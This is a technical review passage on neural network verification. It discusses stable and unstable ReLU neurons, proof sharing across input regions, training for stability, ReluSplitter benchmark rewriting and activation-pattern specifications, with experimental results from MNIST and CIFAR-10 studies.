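α,β-CROWN was 1.52 times faster on average on the reduced networks than on the originals, and it verified 346 of 359 properties instead of 335. This is a small gain for a tenfold reduction in size, probably because stable neurons never needed splitting. Removing them makes each calculation faster but leaves the same unstable neurons to split. Another verifier, VeriNet, verified 102 properties instead of 81, but 18 of the 21 extra properties were on two networks that it could not read in their original form.

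### Comparing many regions around one image

If an attacker can change a few pixels by any amount, each choice of pixels gives a separate input region. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier verifiers avoid checking them all. These verifiers choose larger sets of pixels that together contain every set of five. If a verifier proves that the class stays the same when all the pixels in a larger set vary freely, the proof also covers every five pixels in that set. If the proof fails, the verifier tries smaller sets. Larger sets require fewer proofs, but more neurons can switch in each region.

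Deng and colleagues' verifier uses regions that limit how many altered pixels can lie outside a chosen set. With five altered pixels, it verified 87.2 per cent of the cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5 per cent for the strongest earlier verifier. It also samples regions to plan its search and uses its own formula for bounds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the regions' shape.

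However, the region's shape can matter greatly. The earlier neuron with 784 weights is unstable in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.1, but it is stable in every region where only 30 pixels vary, because switching it requires flipping at least 40 pixels.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, measured how much the set of stable neurons varies between regions around the same image. They used six networks for MNIST and six for CIFAR-10, each with seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons. For each dataset, one network used ordinary training, one used adversarial training with PGD, and four used SABR, TAPS, CURE or CertifiedPatchDefense (CPD), which train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove.

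For each of 100 images per network, they created three families of regions:

- 1,000 regions in which between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels can take any value
- regions in which a patch of 2 × 2 pixels can take any value, 729 for an MNIST image and 1,024 for a CIFAR-10 image
- for MNIST only, between 64 and 1,000 regions that together cover rotations of up to 2 degrees, contrast changes of up to 10 per cent and brightness changes of up to 1 per cent

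They then computed bounds for every neuron in every region. The jointly stable share of a layer at threshold p is the share of its neurons that are provably stable in at least a fraction p of the regions. A neuron that is stable in 950 of 1,000 regions counts at p = 0.9 but not at p = 1.

This experiment isolates the effect of the region, since the network, image and method of computing bounds stay the same. However, it pools regions with 1 altered pixel and regions with 30, so it does not show how quickly neurons become unstable as more pixels vary. Das and colleagues also did not check whether the jointly stable neurons were the ones that never change state on the training data.

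A neuron that is active throughout one region and inactive throughout another would also count as jointly stable. The regions for altered pixels or patches all contain the original image, so this cannot happen with them unless the neuron's pre-activation on that image is exactly zero. It could happen with the geometric changes, but Das and colleagues observed no such case.

### Why a shared proof inherits every unstable neuron

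Das and colleagues studied when one proof can serve many input regions. A proof template is a set of ranges for the neurons in one layer and a proof that any values within those ranges lead to the correct class. For a new region, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If these bounds all fit inside the template, the property holds for that region and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

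To build a template, the verifier uses bisection to find the largest L-infinity ball around the image that it can verify, and takes the ranges at the chosen layer. It then widens them for as long as the proof still works. The difficulty is that a template has to contain the ranges from every region it covers. Suppose a layer has four neurons, with these pre-activation bounds in three regions:

| Neuron | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Smallest template |
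|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.1 to 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.4 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

Each region has one unstable neuron, but the template has three. Each of the four neurons is stable in at least two of the regions, so the jointly stable share is 100 per cent at p = 2/3. At p = 1 it falls to 25 per cent. The relaxation errors, calculated as −lu/(u − l), sum to 0.43 for the template and to at most 0.17 for any single region. A proof that works for each region separately may therefore fail for the template. Using several templates reduces this problem, but each one takes time to build and to compare with new regions.

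### Results by layer and training method

In the first layer, the jointly stable share usually fell quickly as p increased, and a single template covered very few regions. The share fell less in later layers, where templates covered more regions. This pattern was much the same for altered pixels, patches and geometric changes. Das and colleagues suggest that later layers respond to the general content of an image, so similar regions produce similar values.

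Templates generally covered fewer regions for the networks with ordinary or PGD training. This was true mainly of the early layers on MNIST and of every layer on CIFAR-10. Coverage was higher for the other four training methods. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, it was about 80 per cent with TAPS and under 60 per cent with CPD. With CURE, it was between 60 and 80 per cent from the second layer onwards, although the jointly stable share dropped at the strictest thresholds. A template can still be useful if it leaves out the regions that would add the most unstable neurons.

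High joint stability did not guarantee that a proof could be reused. In the early layers of the CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary and PGD training, many neurons were stable in nearly all the regions, but templates covered few of those regions. One possible reason is that joint stability depends only on the sign of a neuron's values, while a template also limits their size. For example, if a template allows values from 1.5 to 3 and a new region gives values from 1 to 2, the neuron is active in both, but the new range does not fit within the template.

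A template that covers many regions may still save little time if it comes late in the network. In a seven-layer network whose layers all take equally long, a template after layer 6 that covers every region saves a seventh of the work. A template after layer 2 that covers 60 per cent of the regions saves 43 per cent of the work, not counting the time needed to build and check it. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tests templates on 200 sample regions per image, then chooses which layers to use and how many templates to build. If none seem worthwhile, it uses no templates.

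A separate experiment compared FastCert with an earlier strategy that always used one template at each of layers 2 and 3. It used 10 images per network and up to 75,000 regions per image, and some regions let 100 or more pixels vary. It excluded the SABR and TAPS networks because the verifier could prove too few of their properties. FastCert was faster in 46 of 48 comparisons, by an average factor of 1.13.

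On one MNIST network trained with PGD, the fixed templates covered 0.5 per cent of the regions and made verification slower than using no templates. The templates FastCert chose covered 88.7 per cent and made verification 1.17 times faster than using none. Where templates could not help, the earlier strategy slowed verification by an average of 10.1 per cent, and FastCert slowed it by 1.6 per cent. Both strategies ran on the same networks and regions, so the 1.13-fold speedup comes from choosing templates better and does not measure the effect of the region.

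## Experiments that change how many neurons are stable

Stable neurons may not be the reason a verifier runs faster on a smaller region, since a smaller region also gives tighter bounds and contains fewer counterexamples. Other researchers have kept the region fixed and changed the network. Most of them train networks to have more stable neurons, but two researchers rewrote trained networks to make stable neurons unstable without changing any output.

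### Penalising bounds on either side of zero

Xiao and colleagues introduced an early training method, ReLU Stable, in 2018, and later studies still use it for comparison. During training, it computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation over the ball of radius ε around a training image. It then adds the following term to the training loss for each neuron:

−tanh(1 + l·u)

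The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1. When l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the term is close to −1. When they have opposite signs, the term is higher and can approach 1. For neuron A of the toy network, the bounds over the full box are −2.1 and 0.5, so the term is 0.05. Over the smaller region where the neuron is stable, the bounds are −1.25 and −0.35, so the term is −0.89. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the weights towards values that give bounds with the same sign. A count of unstable neurons would not work as the loss term, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same and gives training no direction.

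The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training and never misses a neuron that can switch.

Xiao and colleagues trained six MNIST networks that differed only in the weight given to this penalty. The network with the largest weight had 16 per cent as many unstable neurons as the network without the penalty, and verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy was one percentage point lower. Smaller weights made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered test accuracy by less than half a point.

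These speedups are far smaller than the worst-case formula from Zhou and colleagues would suggest. Under that formula, removing six unstable neurons would make the search 64 times smaller. The network probably lost many more than six, which suggests that the verifier was already closing most branches early.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the penalty raised the share of test images that the verifier could prove robust within 120 seconds from 7.1 to 20.3 per cent. But accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.3 to 26.8 per cent, and ordinary accuracy fell from 50.7 to 40.5 per cent. The new network was therefore easier to verify but probably less robust. The comparison is cleaner on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where accuracy under attack stayed at 95.1 per cent while the share proved robust rose from 91.6 to 94.3 per cent.

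Before adding the penalty, Xiao and colleagues had already removed some ReLUs using only the training data. If fewer than 10 per cent of the training images activated a neuron, they replaced its output with zero. If fewer than 10 per cent left it inactive, they replaced the ReLU with a function that passes its input through unchanged. On MNIST, this cut the average solving time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds and raised the share of images proved robust from 89.1 to 91.6 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. The rule also covers neurons that are active on some training images and inactive on others, but the replacement makes them linear for every input, so the verifier does not need to prove that they are stable. As with the fairness networks of Biswas and Rajan, the guarantee covers only the altered network.

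### What the penalty leaves out

The ReLU Stable penalty depends on the radius chosen for training, so training at ε = 0.1 does not prevent a neuron from switching at ε = 0.11.

The penalty also depends only on the product of the bounds, so a neuron with bounds of −1 and 1 gets the same penalty as one with bounds of −0.1 and 10. But the second neuron needs a shift of only 0.1 to become stable, and its relaxation error is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first.

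Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tested a penalty that does distinguish these neurons. It uses the distance to stability, which is the smaller of |l| and u, and gives 1 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) instead penalises upper relaxation lines with slopes close to one half. The two neurons' slopes are 0.5 and 0.99, so the first again gets the larger penalty.

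Tsay's networks approximate mathematical functions, and the task is to find a network's lowest output over a box of inputs. This task uses the same mixed-integer constraints as exact verification. The distance penalty consistently produced better models than the ReLU Stable penalty. Tsay also penalised the width of the bounds, u − l, regardless of their signs. In a network with three layers of 25 neurons, this reduced the unstable neurons from all 75 to between 32 and 43 on two of the test functions. The solver then finished in under a second for most of the networks trained on the simpler functions. Without any penalty, it did not finish within its 30-minute limit on the deepest networks.

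Tsay notes that narrow bounds can still straddle zero and that wide bounds can lie entirely on one side of it. In practice, training for narrower bounds also made many neurons stable. Both changes help the solver, so it is unclear how much each contributed to these speedups.

### Eighteen training methods and three verifiers

Xu and colleagues compared 18 training algorithms, each combining one of three ways of stabilising neurons with one of the six estimators described earlier. The first way is the ReLU Stable penalty. The second, bias shaping, changes a neuron's offset directly. For example, if the estimated bounds are −0.2 and 2.2, adding 0.2 to the offset moves them to 0 and 2.4, which makes the neuron stable. The third, stable pruning, switches off unstable neurons whose upper bound is only slightly above zero. Further training lets the rest of the network adjust.

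The study used two fully connected MNIST networks, with two and six layers of 256 neurons, and a convolutional CIFAR-10 network. Xu and colleagues had found that verifiers could solve about 90% of the 2022 competition problems within 30 seconds, often by running a quick attack or computing rough bounds. They therefore chose radii near the point where the answers change from mostly verified to mostly falsified. The MNIST radii ranged from 0.012 to 0.020. Each network had 50 problems, made by pairing ten images with five radii, and each verifier had 300 seconds per problem.

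The best combinations increased the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points in the two-layer network and by 55 in the six-layer network without reducing accuracy. The convolutional network had little room for improvement because most of its neurons were already stable. Training for stability let verifiers solve up to 5.92 times as many problems, depending on the network and verifier, again without reducing accuracy. The verifier MN-BaB already solved all 50 problems for the two-layer network, but training for stability made it 14 times faster. Giving up about one percentage point of accuracy made it more than 30 times faster.

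"Solved" here includes both verified and falsified properties. Retraining changes which properties are true, so a verifier could solve more problems because the network became more robust or because its counterexamples became easier to find. The average times exclude runs that timed out, so the averages for two networks may cover different problems.

Three estimators performed best with the ReLU Stable penalty, though no single estimator was best for every network and verifier. Two of the three use interval arithmetic and a more precise version of it. The third uses only the training images in the current batch and computes no bounds over a ball, so it encourages neurons to be sample-stable. Its performance suggests that training neurons to be sample-stable can also make them stable in small balls around test images, but it is not evidence about neurons that ordinary training happens to leave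 sample-stable. The most precise estimator was of little practical use with the penalty because it made training more than five times slower.

### Training neurons to keep their sign

Neuron behaviour consistency, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025), also avoids computing bounds. Its aim is for each neuron's pre-activation to have the same sign at a training image x and at every image x′ in the ball around it. Checking every x′ is impossible during training, so the method looks for one that breaks the agreement as badly as possible:

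1. It picks a random x′ in the ball.
2. It measures how similar the neurons' pre-activations are at x and x′.
3. It changes the pixels of x′ slightly in the direction that most reduces this similarity, keeping x′ inside the ball.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 ten times, then adjusts the network's weights to classify x correctly and make the pre-activations at x and x′ more similar.

A count of matching signs, like a count of unstable neurons, would give training no useful gradient. Liu and colleagues therefore use cosine similarity, which treats a layer's pre-activations as a vector and measures the angle between the vectors for x and x′, with a score of 1 if they point in the same direction. The method gives more weight to layers with fewer neurons, and a separate term keeps the network's outputs similar.

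Cosine similarity can be high even when a neuron's sign changes. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with pre-activations (10, 0.1) at x and (10, −0.1) at x′. The similarity is 0.9998, although the second neuron has switched. Similarity can also be low when no neuron switches. For example, it is only 0.2 between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neurons with pre-activations close to zero switch most easily but hardly affect the score, which depends mostly on the neurons with large pre-activations.

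Liu and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to measure stability because a neuron's pre-activation can have the same sign at x and x′ but a different sign elsewhere in the ball.

### The same networks at three radii

The MNIST networks were trained with ε = 0.3, and each was then tested at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on 1,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The comparison methods were ReLU Stable and two kinds of adversarial training: the standard method based on PGD, and TRADES, which trains a network to give similar predictions for an image and an altered copy.

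The table shows three of the networks. The small one has 4,804 ReLUs and the large one has 48,064, according to the layer sizes in a longer version of Liu and colleagues' paper. Multiplying these totals by the share of neurons not provably stable gives the approximate number of unstable neurons. The "survived attack" column gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly after a 100-step PGD attack, which is an upper limit on the share that a verifier could prove robust.

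| Network and training | ε | Stable neurons (%) | Unstable neurons | Verified (%) | Survived attack (%) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, TRADES | 0.1 | 72.0 | 1,300 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 3.6 |
| | 0.2 | 34.8 | 3,100 | 89.5 | 95.7 | 13.7 |
| | 0.3 | 6.2 | 4,500 | 29.4 | 93.1 | 81.1 |
| Small, behaviour consistency | 0.1 | 84.7 | 700 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 3.0 |
| | 0.2 | 64.5 | 1,700 | 92.2 | 95.6 | 7.3 |
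| | 0.3 | 47.8 | 2,500 | 60.1 | 91.3 | 47.8 |
| Large, behaviour consistency | 0.1 | 92.1 | 3,800 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 4.0 |
| | 0.2 | 68.7 | 15,000 | 46.3 | 96.0 | 68.4 |
| | 0.3 | 52.5 | 22,800 | 0.0 | 91.9 | 107.7 |

Within each group of three rows, only the radius ε changes; the weights, images and verifier stay the same. In the TRADES network, increasing ε from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the share of stable neurons from 72.0 to 6.2 per cent. The share of verified properties fell by 7 percentage points between 0.1 and 0.2, then by 60 between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, for at least 63.7 per cent of the images, the attack failed but the verifier did not prove robustness.

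Behaviour consistency kept far more neurons stable at the larger radii. In the small network at ε = 0.3, it raised the share of verified properties from 29.4 to 60.1 per cent, though the network withstood the attack on slightly fewer images. Searching for one bad input near each training image can therefore make many more neurons provably stable over the balls around test images.

The comparison with ReLU Stable is less convincing. In Liu and colleagues' version, 2.4 per cent of the small network's neurons were stable and 7.0 per cent of properties were verified at ε = 0.3. Xiao and colleagues had proved 80.7 per cent of test images robust at the same radius, with the same network layout, the same 120-second limit and an older verifier. Liu and colleagues say they used the original settings, but their version may have lacked the ℓ1 penalty and pruning that Xiao and colleagues also used, which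 could explain the difference.

### Half the neurons stable and no property verified

The large network's last row shows that having many stable neurons does not guarantee successful verification. At ε = 0.3, 52.5 per cent of its neurons were stable, but the verifier proved no properties for the 1,000 images. The small TRADES network had 6.2 per cent stable neurons at that radius, and the verifier proved 29.4 per cent of its properties. About 92 per cent of the images survived the attack on the large network, and the verifier ran out of time on every property it did not falsify.

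Network size is part of the explanation. Stable neurons made up a larger share of the large network, but it still had about 22,800 unstable neurons, five times as many as the small one. The number of unstable neurons affects verification more than the percentage of neurons that are stable.

The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the verification results either. At ε = 0.2, the large network had about 15,000 unstable neurons and 46.3 per cent of its properties were verified, a higher share than for the small TRADES network at ε = 0.3, which had 4,500 unstable neurons. Liu and colleagues also trained a large network with both ReLU Stable and behaviour consistency, which allows an even closer comparison. At ε = 0.3, 53.8 per cent of its neurons were stable and 91.2 per cent of the images survived the attack, almost the same as with behaviour consistency alone, but the verifier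 proved 38.9 per cent of its properties instead of none.

The most likely reason is that its bounds were tighter, since neurons whose bounds barely cross zero add little relaxation error. If 100 unstable neurons each subtract their output from the correct class's lead, their errors add up to at most 0.5 when each neuron's bounds are −0.01 and 0.01, but can reach 50 when the bounds are −1 and 1. The ReLU Stable penalty acts on computed bounds, so it may have narrowed them, whereas behaviour consistency does not compute bounds. Liu and colleagues do not report the widths of the bounds, so this is a guess. The two networks might also differ in which neurons are unstable, or in how far ahead the correct class is.

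Verification outcomes also depend on how robust the network actually is. In the CIFAR-10 experiments at ε = 2/255, only 10 per cent of the images survived an attack on the networks with ordinary training, so the verifier could prove at most 10 per cent of the properties, however many neurons were stable.

Liu and colleagues also varied the strength of their method on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, using 50 properties at ε = 2/255. "Time" here covers only the properties that the verifier proved or timed out on.

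| Strength | Test accuracy (%) | Stable neurons (%) | Verified (%) | Survived attack (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 180 |
| 1 | 72.2 | 42.1 | 22 | 49.1 | 96 |
| 3 | 70.0 | 60.9 | 34 | 53.2 | 71 |
| 6 | 67.1 | 71.8 | 32 | 52.5 | 43 |
| 9 | 66.0 | 74.3 | 32 | 52.5 | 34 |

As the strength increased to 3, the shares of stable neurons, verified properties and images that survived the attack all rose, so the rise in verified properties cannot be attributed to stability alone. Above 3, more neurons became stable, but robustness and the share of verified properties levelled off. The time still fell by half. There were only 50 properties, so the difference between 34 and 32 per cent is a single property.

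### Making stable neurons unstable

Retraining changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of stability. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (Li and Nguyen, 2025) introduces ReluSplitter, a tool that avoids this problem by adding unstable neurons to a trained network without changing the network's output for any input.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z is x₁ + x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2. Then z lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is stable and active. ReluSplitter picks a threshold inside that range, such as 4.5, and replaces the neuron with three others:

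- a = ReLU(z − 4.5)
- b = ReLU(4.5 − z)
- m = ReLU(a − b + 4.5)

If z is 6, a is 1.5 and b is 0, so m is 6. If z is 4, a is 0 and b is 0.5, so m is 4. The value of m always equals the original neuron's output. But the pre-activation of a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and that of b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both new neurons are unstable. When z is 4.5, a verifier that relaxes them separately allows each to output anything from 0 to about 0.94, so the pre-activation of m can be anywhere from 3.56 to 5.44, whereas the original neuron's output was exactly 4.5.

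The tool can also scale a and b by different factors and undo the scaling in m. The third neuron sits in an extra layer, and the outputs of neurons that ReluSplitter does not split pass through that layer unchanged. In a convolutional network, one filter produces many neurons that share an offset, so the tool replaces the whole filter and picks the threshold that makes the largest number of those neurons unstable.

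The new network is larger, and size alone could slow a verifier down. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control network of the same size for each problem. It replaces ReLU(z) with two neurons, such as ReLU(0.3z) and ReLU(0.7z), and adds their outputs. The inputs to both neurons have the same sign as z, so both are stable whenever the original neuron was.

### Slowdowns by verifier

Li and Nguyen started with problems that a verifier could solve within 60 seconds for ACAS Xu and 120 seconds for the image networks. They allowed three times as long for the rewritten versions, ran everything with five random seeds and used the median time for each problem. In the fully connected networks, they replaced first-layer neurons that were always active. In the convolutional networks, they replaced every first-layer filter. The table gives the time relative to the original network, so 2 means twice as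 long.

| Problems | Verifier | Control, mean | ReluSplitter, mean | ReluSplitter, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (156) | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, fully connected (41) | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
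| | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (86) | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| CIFAR-10, residual and convolutional (67) | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

On the fully connected MNIST networks, the extra unstable neurons made verification 6 to 13 times slower on average, while the control had little effect. The medians are much lower because many of the problems were trivial and most of their running time went to loading the network. For α,β-CROWN, the typical MNIST problem took only 10 per cent longer, but one took about 150 times as long. These figures understate some slowdowns because a run that timed out is counted as taking only the time limit. Marabou timed out on 13 of the 41 MNIST problems, α,β-CROWN on three, nnenum on one and NeuralSAT on none. Li and Nguyen reran 55 convolutional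 and residual problems on which α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT had timed out, allowing 20 minutes each, and only seven were solved.

α,β-CROWN did not slow down at all on ACAS Xu. This is probably because it splits input ranges there, so extra unstable neurons add no branches of their own.

This is stronger causal evidence than retraining can provide. The original and rewritten networks have the same accuracy, counterexamples and robustness radius around every image, so none of these can explain the slowdown. The control rules out size as the main cause for the fully connected networks. It is less reliable for the convolutional ones, because replacing a whole filter also adds copies of neurons that were already unstable. This might help explain why α,β-CROWN took four times as long on the residual control networks, although it also timed out on some controls whose ReluSplitter versions it solved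 easily.

The experiment still doesn't separate the effect of the number of unstable neurons from that of looser bounds, because each replacement changes both. The added neurons also aren't typical of trained ones. Except at the boundary where both are zero, a is active exactly when b is inactive, so a verifier that uses this fact needs only two cases for each pair instead of four. The time saved by removing the same number of unstable neurons from an ordinary network might therefore be larger or smaller than the time ReluSplitter adds.

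ReluSplitter also shows that two networks can compute the same function with different numbers of stable neurons. The original neuron in the example is active for every input in its region, but a and b would each be active for some inputs and inactive for others in any sample with values of z above and below 4.5. A count of sample-stable neurons therefore describes how a network computes its function.

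The verification competition now uses these rewritten networks to test new tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a set that includes original and rewritten problems. Ladner and colleagues list a new version for 2026.

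## Using activation patterns from training data to define the verified region

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses neuron states to define the region to be verified. Suppose a neuron is active on almost every training image of the digit 1. The region then includes only inputs that activate this neuron, so the verifier doesn't have to prove that the neuron stays active throughout a chosen ball. The paper does this for hundreds of neurons at once. The list of neurons that must be active and neurons that must be inactive is called a neural activation pattern (NAP), and an input follows the pattern if every listed neuron is in the required state.

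### Distances between images of the same digit

Geng and colleagues wanted a region that contains images the network has not seen before. They measured the L-infinity distance between all pairs of MNIST images with the same label. For every digit, even the two closest images were well over 0.05 apart, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. A ball of that radius around one image therefore contains no other MNIST image of the same digit.

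These distances are large because the L-infinity distance is the biggest difference in any single pixel. Shifting a pen stroke sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, so two almost identical digits can be nearly 1 apart.

Larger balls don't solve the problem, because they can include images that the network misclassifies. In the conference version of the paper, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) describe a test image of a 1 whose nearest training image is 0.5294 away. The network mistakes an altered copy of that training image, 0.2 away from the original, for an 8. Any ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image also contains this copy, so the property is false there and no verifier can prove it. They put the share of test images covered by balls around training images at zero.

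An activation pattern needs only one proof per class, after which a single run of the network shows whether a new image follows the pattern. If a user centred a ball on each new image instead, they would have to run the verifier every time. Defining a pattern requires only the network and its training data, whereas other researchers use a generative model to describe likely inputs.

### Building the pattern

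The method has one setting, the tolerance δ, and works on one class at a time:

1. Run every training image of the class through the network and count how often each neuron is active.
2. List a neuron as active if it was active on at least a share δ of the images.
3. List a neuron as inactive if it was active on at most a share 1 − δ.
4. Leave all other neurons free.

With δ = 1.0, the pattern lists exactly the neurons that are sample-stable on the training images of that class. Lowering δ adds neurons that have the same state on all but a few of those images. This makes the pattern stricter, because an input has to satisfy more conditions, although the paper calls it relaxing the pattern.

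Geng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of six neurons that sorts points on a plane into two classes. The ten training points of one class produce three combinations of states:

| Points | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neuron 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |

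With δ = 1.0, the pattern lists neurons 2 to 5, and all ten points follow it. With δ = 0.8, it also lists neuron 1 as active, since eight points activate it, and neuron 6 as inactive, since nine points don't activate it. Each condition holds for at least eight points, but only seven follow the whole pattern, because the two points that break the condition on neuron 1 are different from the one that breaks the condition on neuron 6.

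The paper's formal definition requires a share δ of the class to follow the whole pattern. The algorithm applies δ to each neuron separately, so it doesn't guarantee this, and Geng and colleagues describe it as approximate.

### How the pattern changes the verifier's constraints

A verifier normally has to allow for both states of a ReLU, active and inactive. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) represents these states as two alternative sets of linear constraints. An activation pattern fixes the state of every neuron it lists, so only one of the two sets applies to each of those neurons.

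If the pattern lists a neuron as active, Geng and colleagues replace its ReLU in the Marabou query with the constraints h = z and z ≥ 0, where z is the neuron's pre-activation and h is its output. For a neuron listed as inactive, the constraints are h = 0 and z ≤ 0. Marabou then neither relaxes these neurons nor splits on them. In an MNIST network with four layers of 256 neurons, the pattern for digit 0 at δ = 0.99 lists 751 of the 1,024 neurons, which leaves at most 273 to split on.

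A verifier also treats a provably stable neuron as linear, but in that case the region already determines the sign of z. An activation pattern imposes the sign as an extra condition, which removes inputs from the region. For the earlier neuron z = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, a pattern that lists it as active adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5. This cuts off the corner of the unit square where the neuron is inactive, but the neuron is still unstable over the whole square.

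The verifier can also restrict the region to inputs that follow a pattern and lie within a ball. Without the ball, the region can extend far from any training image. It may also be non-convex, because each combination of states for the free neurons adds its own polyhedron.

### How many test images follow the patterns

The table shows how many MNIST test images followed the pattern for their own digit. The last column counts cases in which an image followed the pattern for a different digit.

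| δ | Digit 0 (of 980) | Digit 1 (of 1,135) | All digits (of 10,000) | Followed another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 967 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 775 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 376 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 111 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

With δ = 1.0, only 2.5 per cent of the test images switched any neuron that had kept the same state on all the training images of their digit. Sample stability within a class therefore usually holds for new images from the same source.

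For digit 0, the number of images that followed the pattern fell from 967 to 775 when δ changed from 1.0 to 0.99. The reason is the same as in the six-neuron network, but this pattern has hundreds of conditions. If each of 751 neurons had an independent 1 per cent chance of being in the wrong state, an image would follow the whole pattern with probability 0.99^751, about 0.05 per cent. In fact, 79 per cent of the 980 images followed it, so either most of the neurons must have far fewer exceptions than δ allows, or the exceptions must occur mostly in the same unusual images.

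### What Marabou proved on MNIST

For a training image of a 1, Marabou found three kinds of misclassified images within a radius of 0.2. Adding the δ = 1.0 pattern let it rule out only two of the nine wrong digits. With the δ = 0.99 pattern, it ruled out all nine even without the radius limit, so the network classifies every input that follows this pattern as a 1.

That pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of digit 1, or 84 per cent. This figure applies only to digit 1, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of "the data on MNIST". Across all ten digits, 78 per cent of the test images followed the δ = 0.99 pattern for their digit. Geng and colleagues report the proof over the whole input space only for digit 1. No such proof is possible for digit 9 on the four-layer network, because Marabou found an input that follows the digit's δ = 0.99 pattern but that the network does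 not classify as a 9.

Geng and colleagues also took seven MNIST problems with known counterexamples from the 2021 competition. They checked each image against the nine wrong digits separately, with a time limit of 10 minutes. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 1.0, Marabou verified 33 of the 63 cases, found counterexamples in 10 and timed out on 20. Only one of the seven images passed all nine checks. With δ = 0.99, all seven passed at ε = 0.05, and six passed at ε = 0.3.

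The δ = 1.0 patterns are also too loose because they overlap. For every pair of digits, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns. The network can't assign that input to both digits, so at most one of the ten patterns could be verified over the whole input space. With δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns. Some pairs needed no verifier, because one pattern requires a neuron to be active and the other requires it to be inactive.

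### Weaker results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. It had no δ = 1.0 pattern, presumably because no neuron kept the same state on every training image of a class. Geng and colleagues therefore used lower values of δ, again on seven images with known counterexamples. They checked each image against one wrong class instead of all nine, following the competition's rules. The table shows how many of the seven passed.

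| δ | ε = 0.012 | ε = 0.024 | ε = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The paper bases its claim of a tenfold larger verifiable radius on the three successes at ε = 0.12. They required δ = 0.90, and on MNIST only 8 per cent of test images followed their patterns at that setting. Geng and colleagues do not give the corresponding share for CIFAR-10, or say whether the seven images follow the patterns themselves. If an image does not follow its pattern, it may be that no input in the ball does, and the property would then hold trivially.

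### Counterexamples outside the pattern

Adding a pattern does not change the network, so the seven MNIST images that passed at ε = 0.05 still have misclassified copies within that distance. These copies no longer count as counterexamples because each one switches at least one neuron listed in the pattern, which puts it outside the verified region.

These results therefore can't show that the listed neurons are stable in the ball, and one case suggests that a listed neuron is unstable there. The image that passed all nine checks at δ = 1.0 was a 0. If it follows the pattern for its digit, as nearly 99 per cent of the test images of 0 do, then its misclassified copy must change the state of a neuron that kept the same state on every training image of a 0. That neuron would then be sample-stable on the class but unstable in a ball of radius 0.05. However, this is only one image, and the neuron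 may well change state on images of other digits.

An input that follows a verified pattern also has no guaranteed safety margin. In the unit-square example, the point (0.26, 0.26) satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, but lowering both coordinates by 0.011 moves it out of the region that the proof covers. By contrast, a verified ball around an image guarantees the same answer for every change up to ε.

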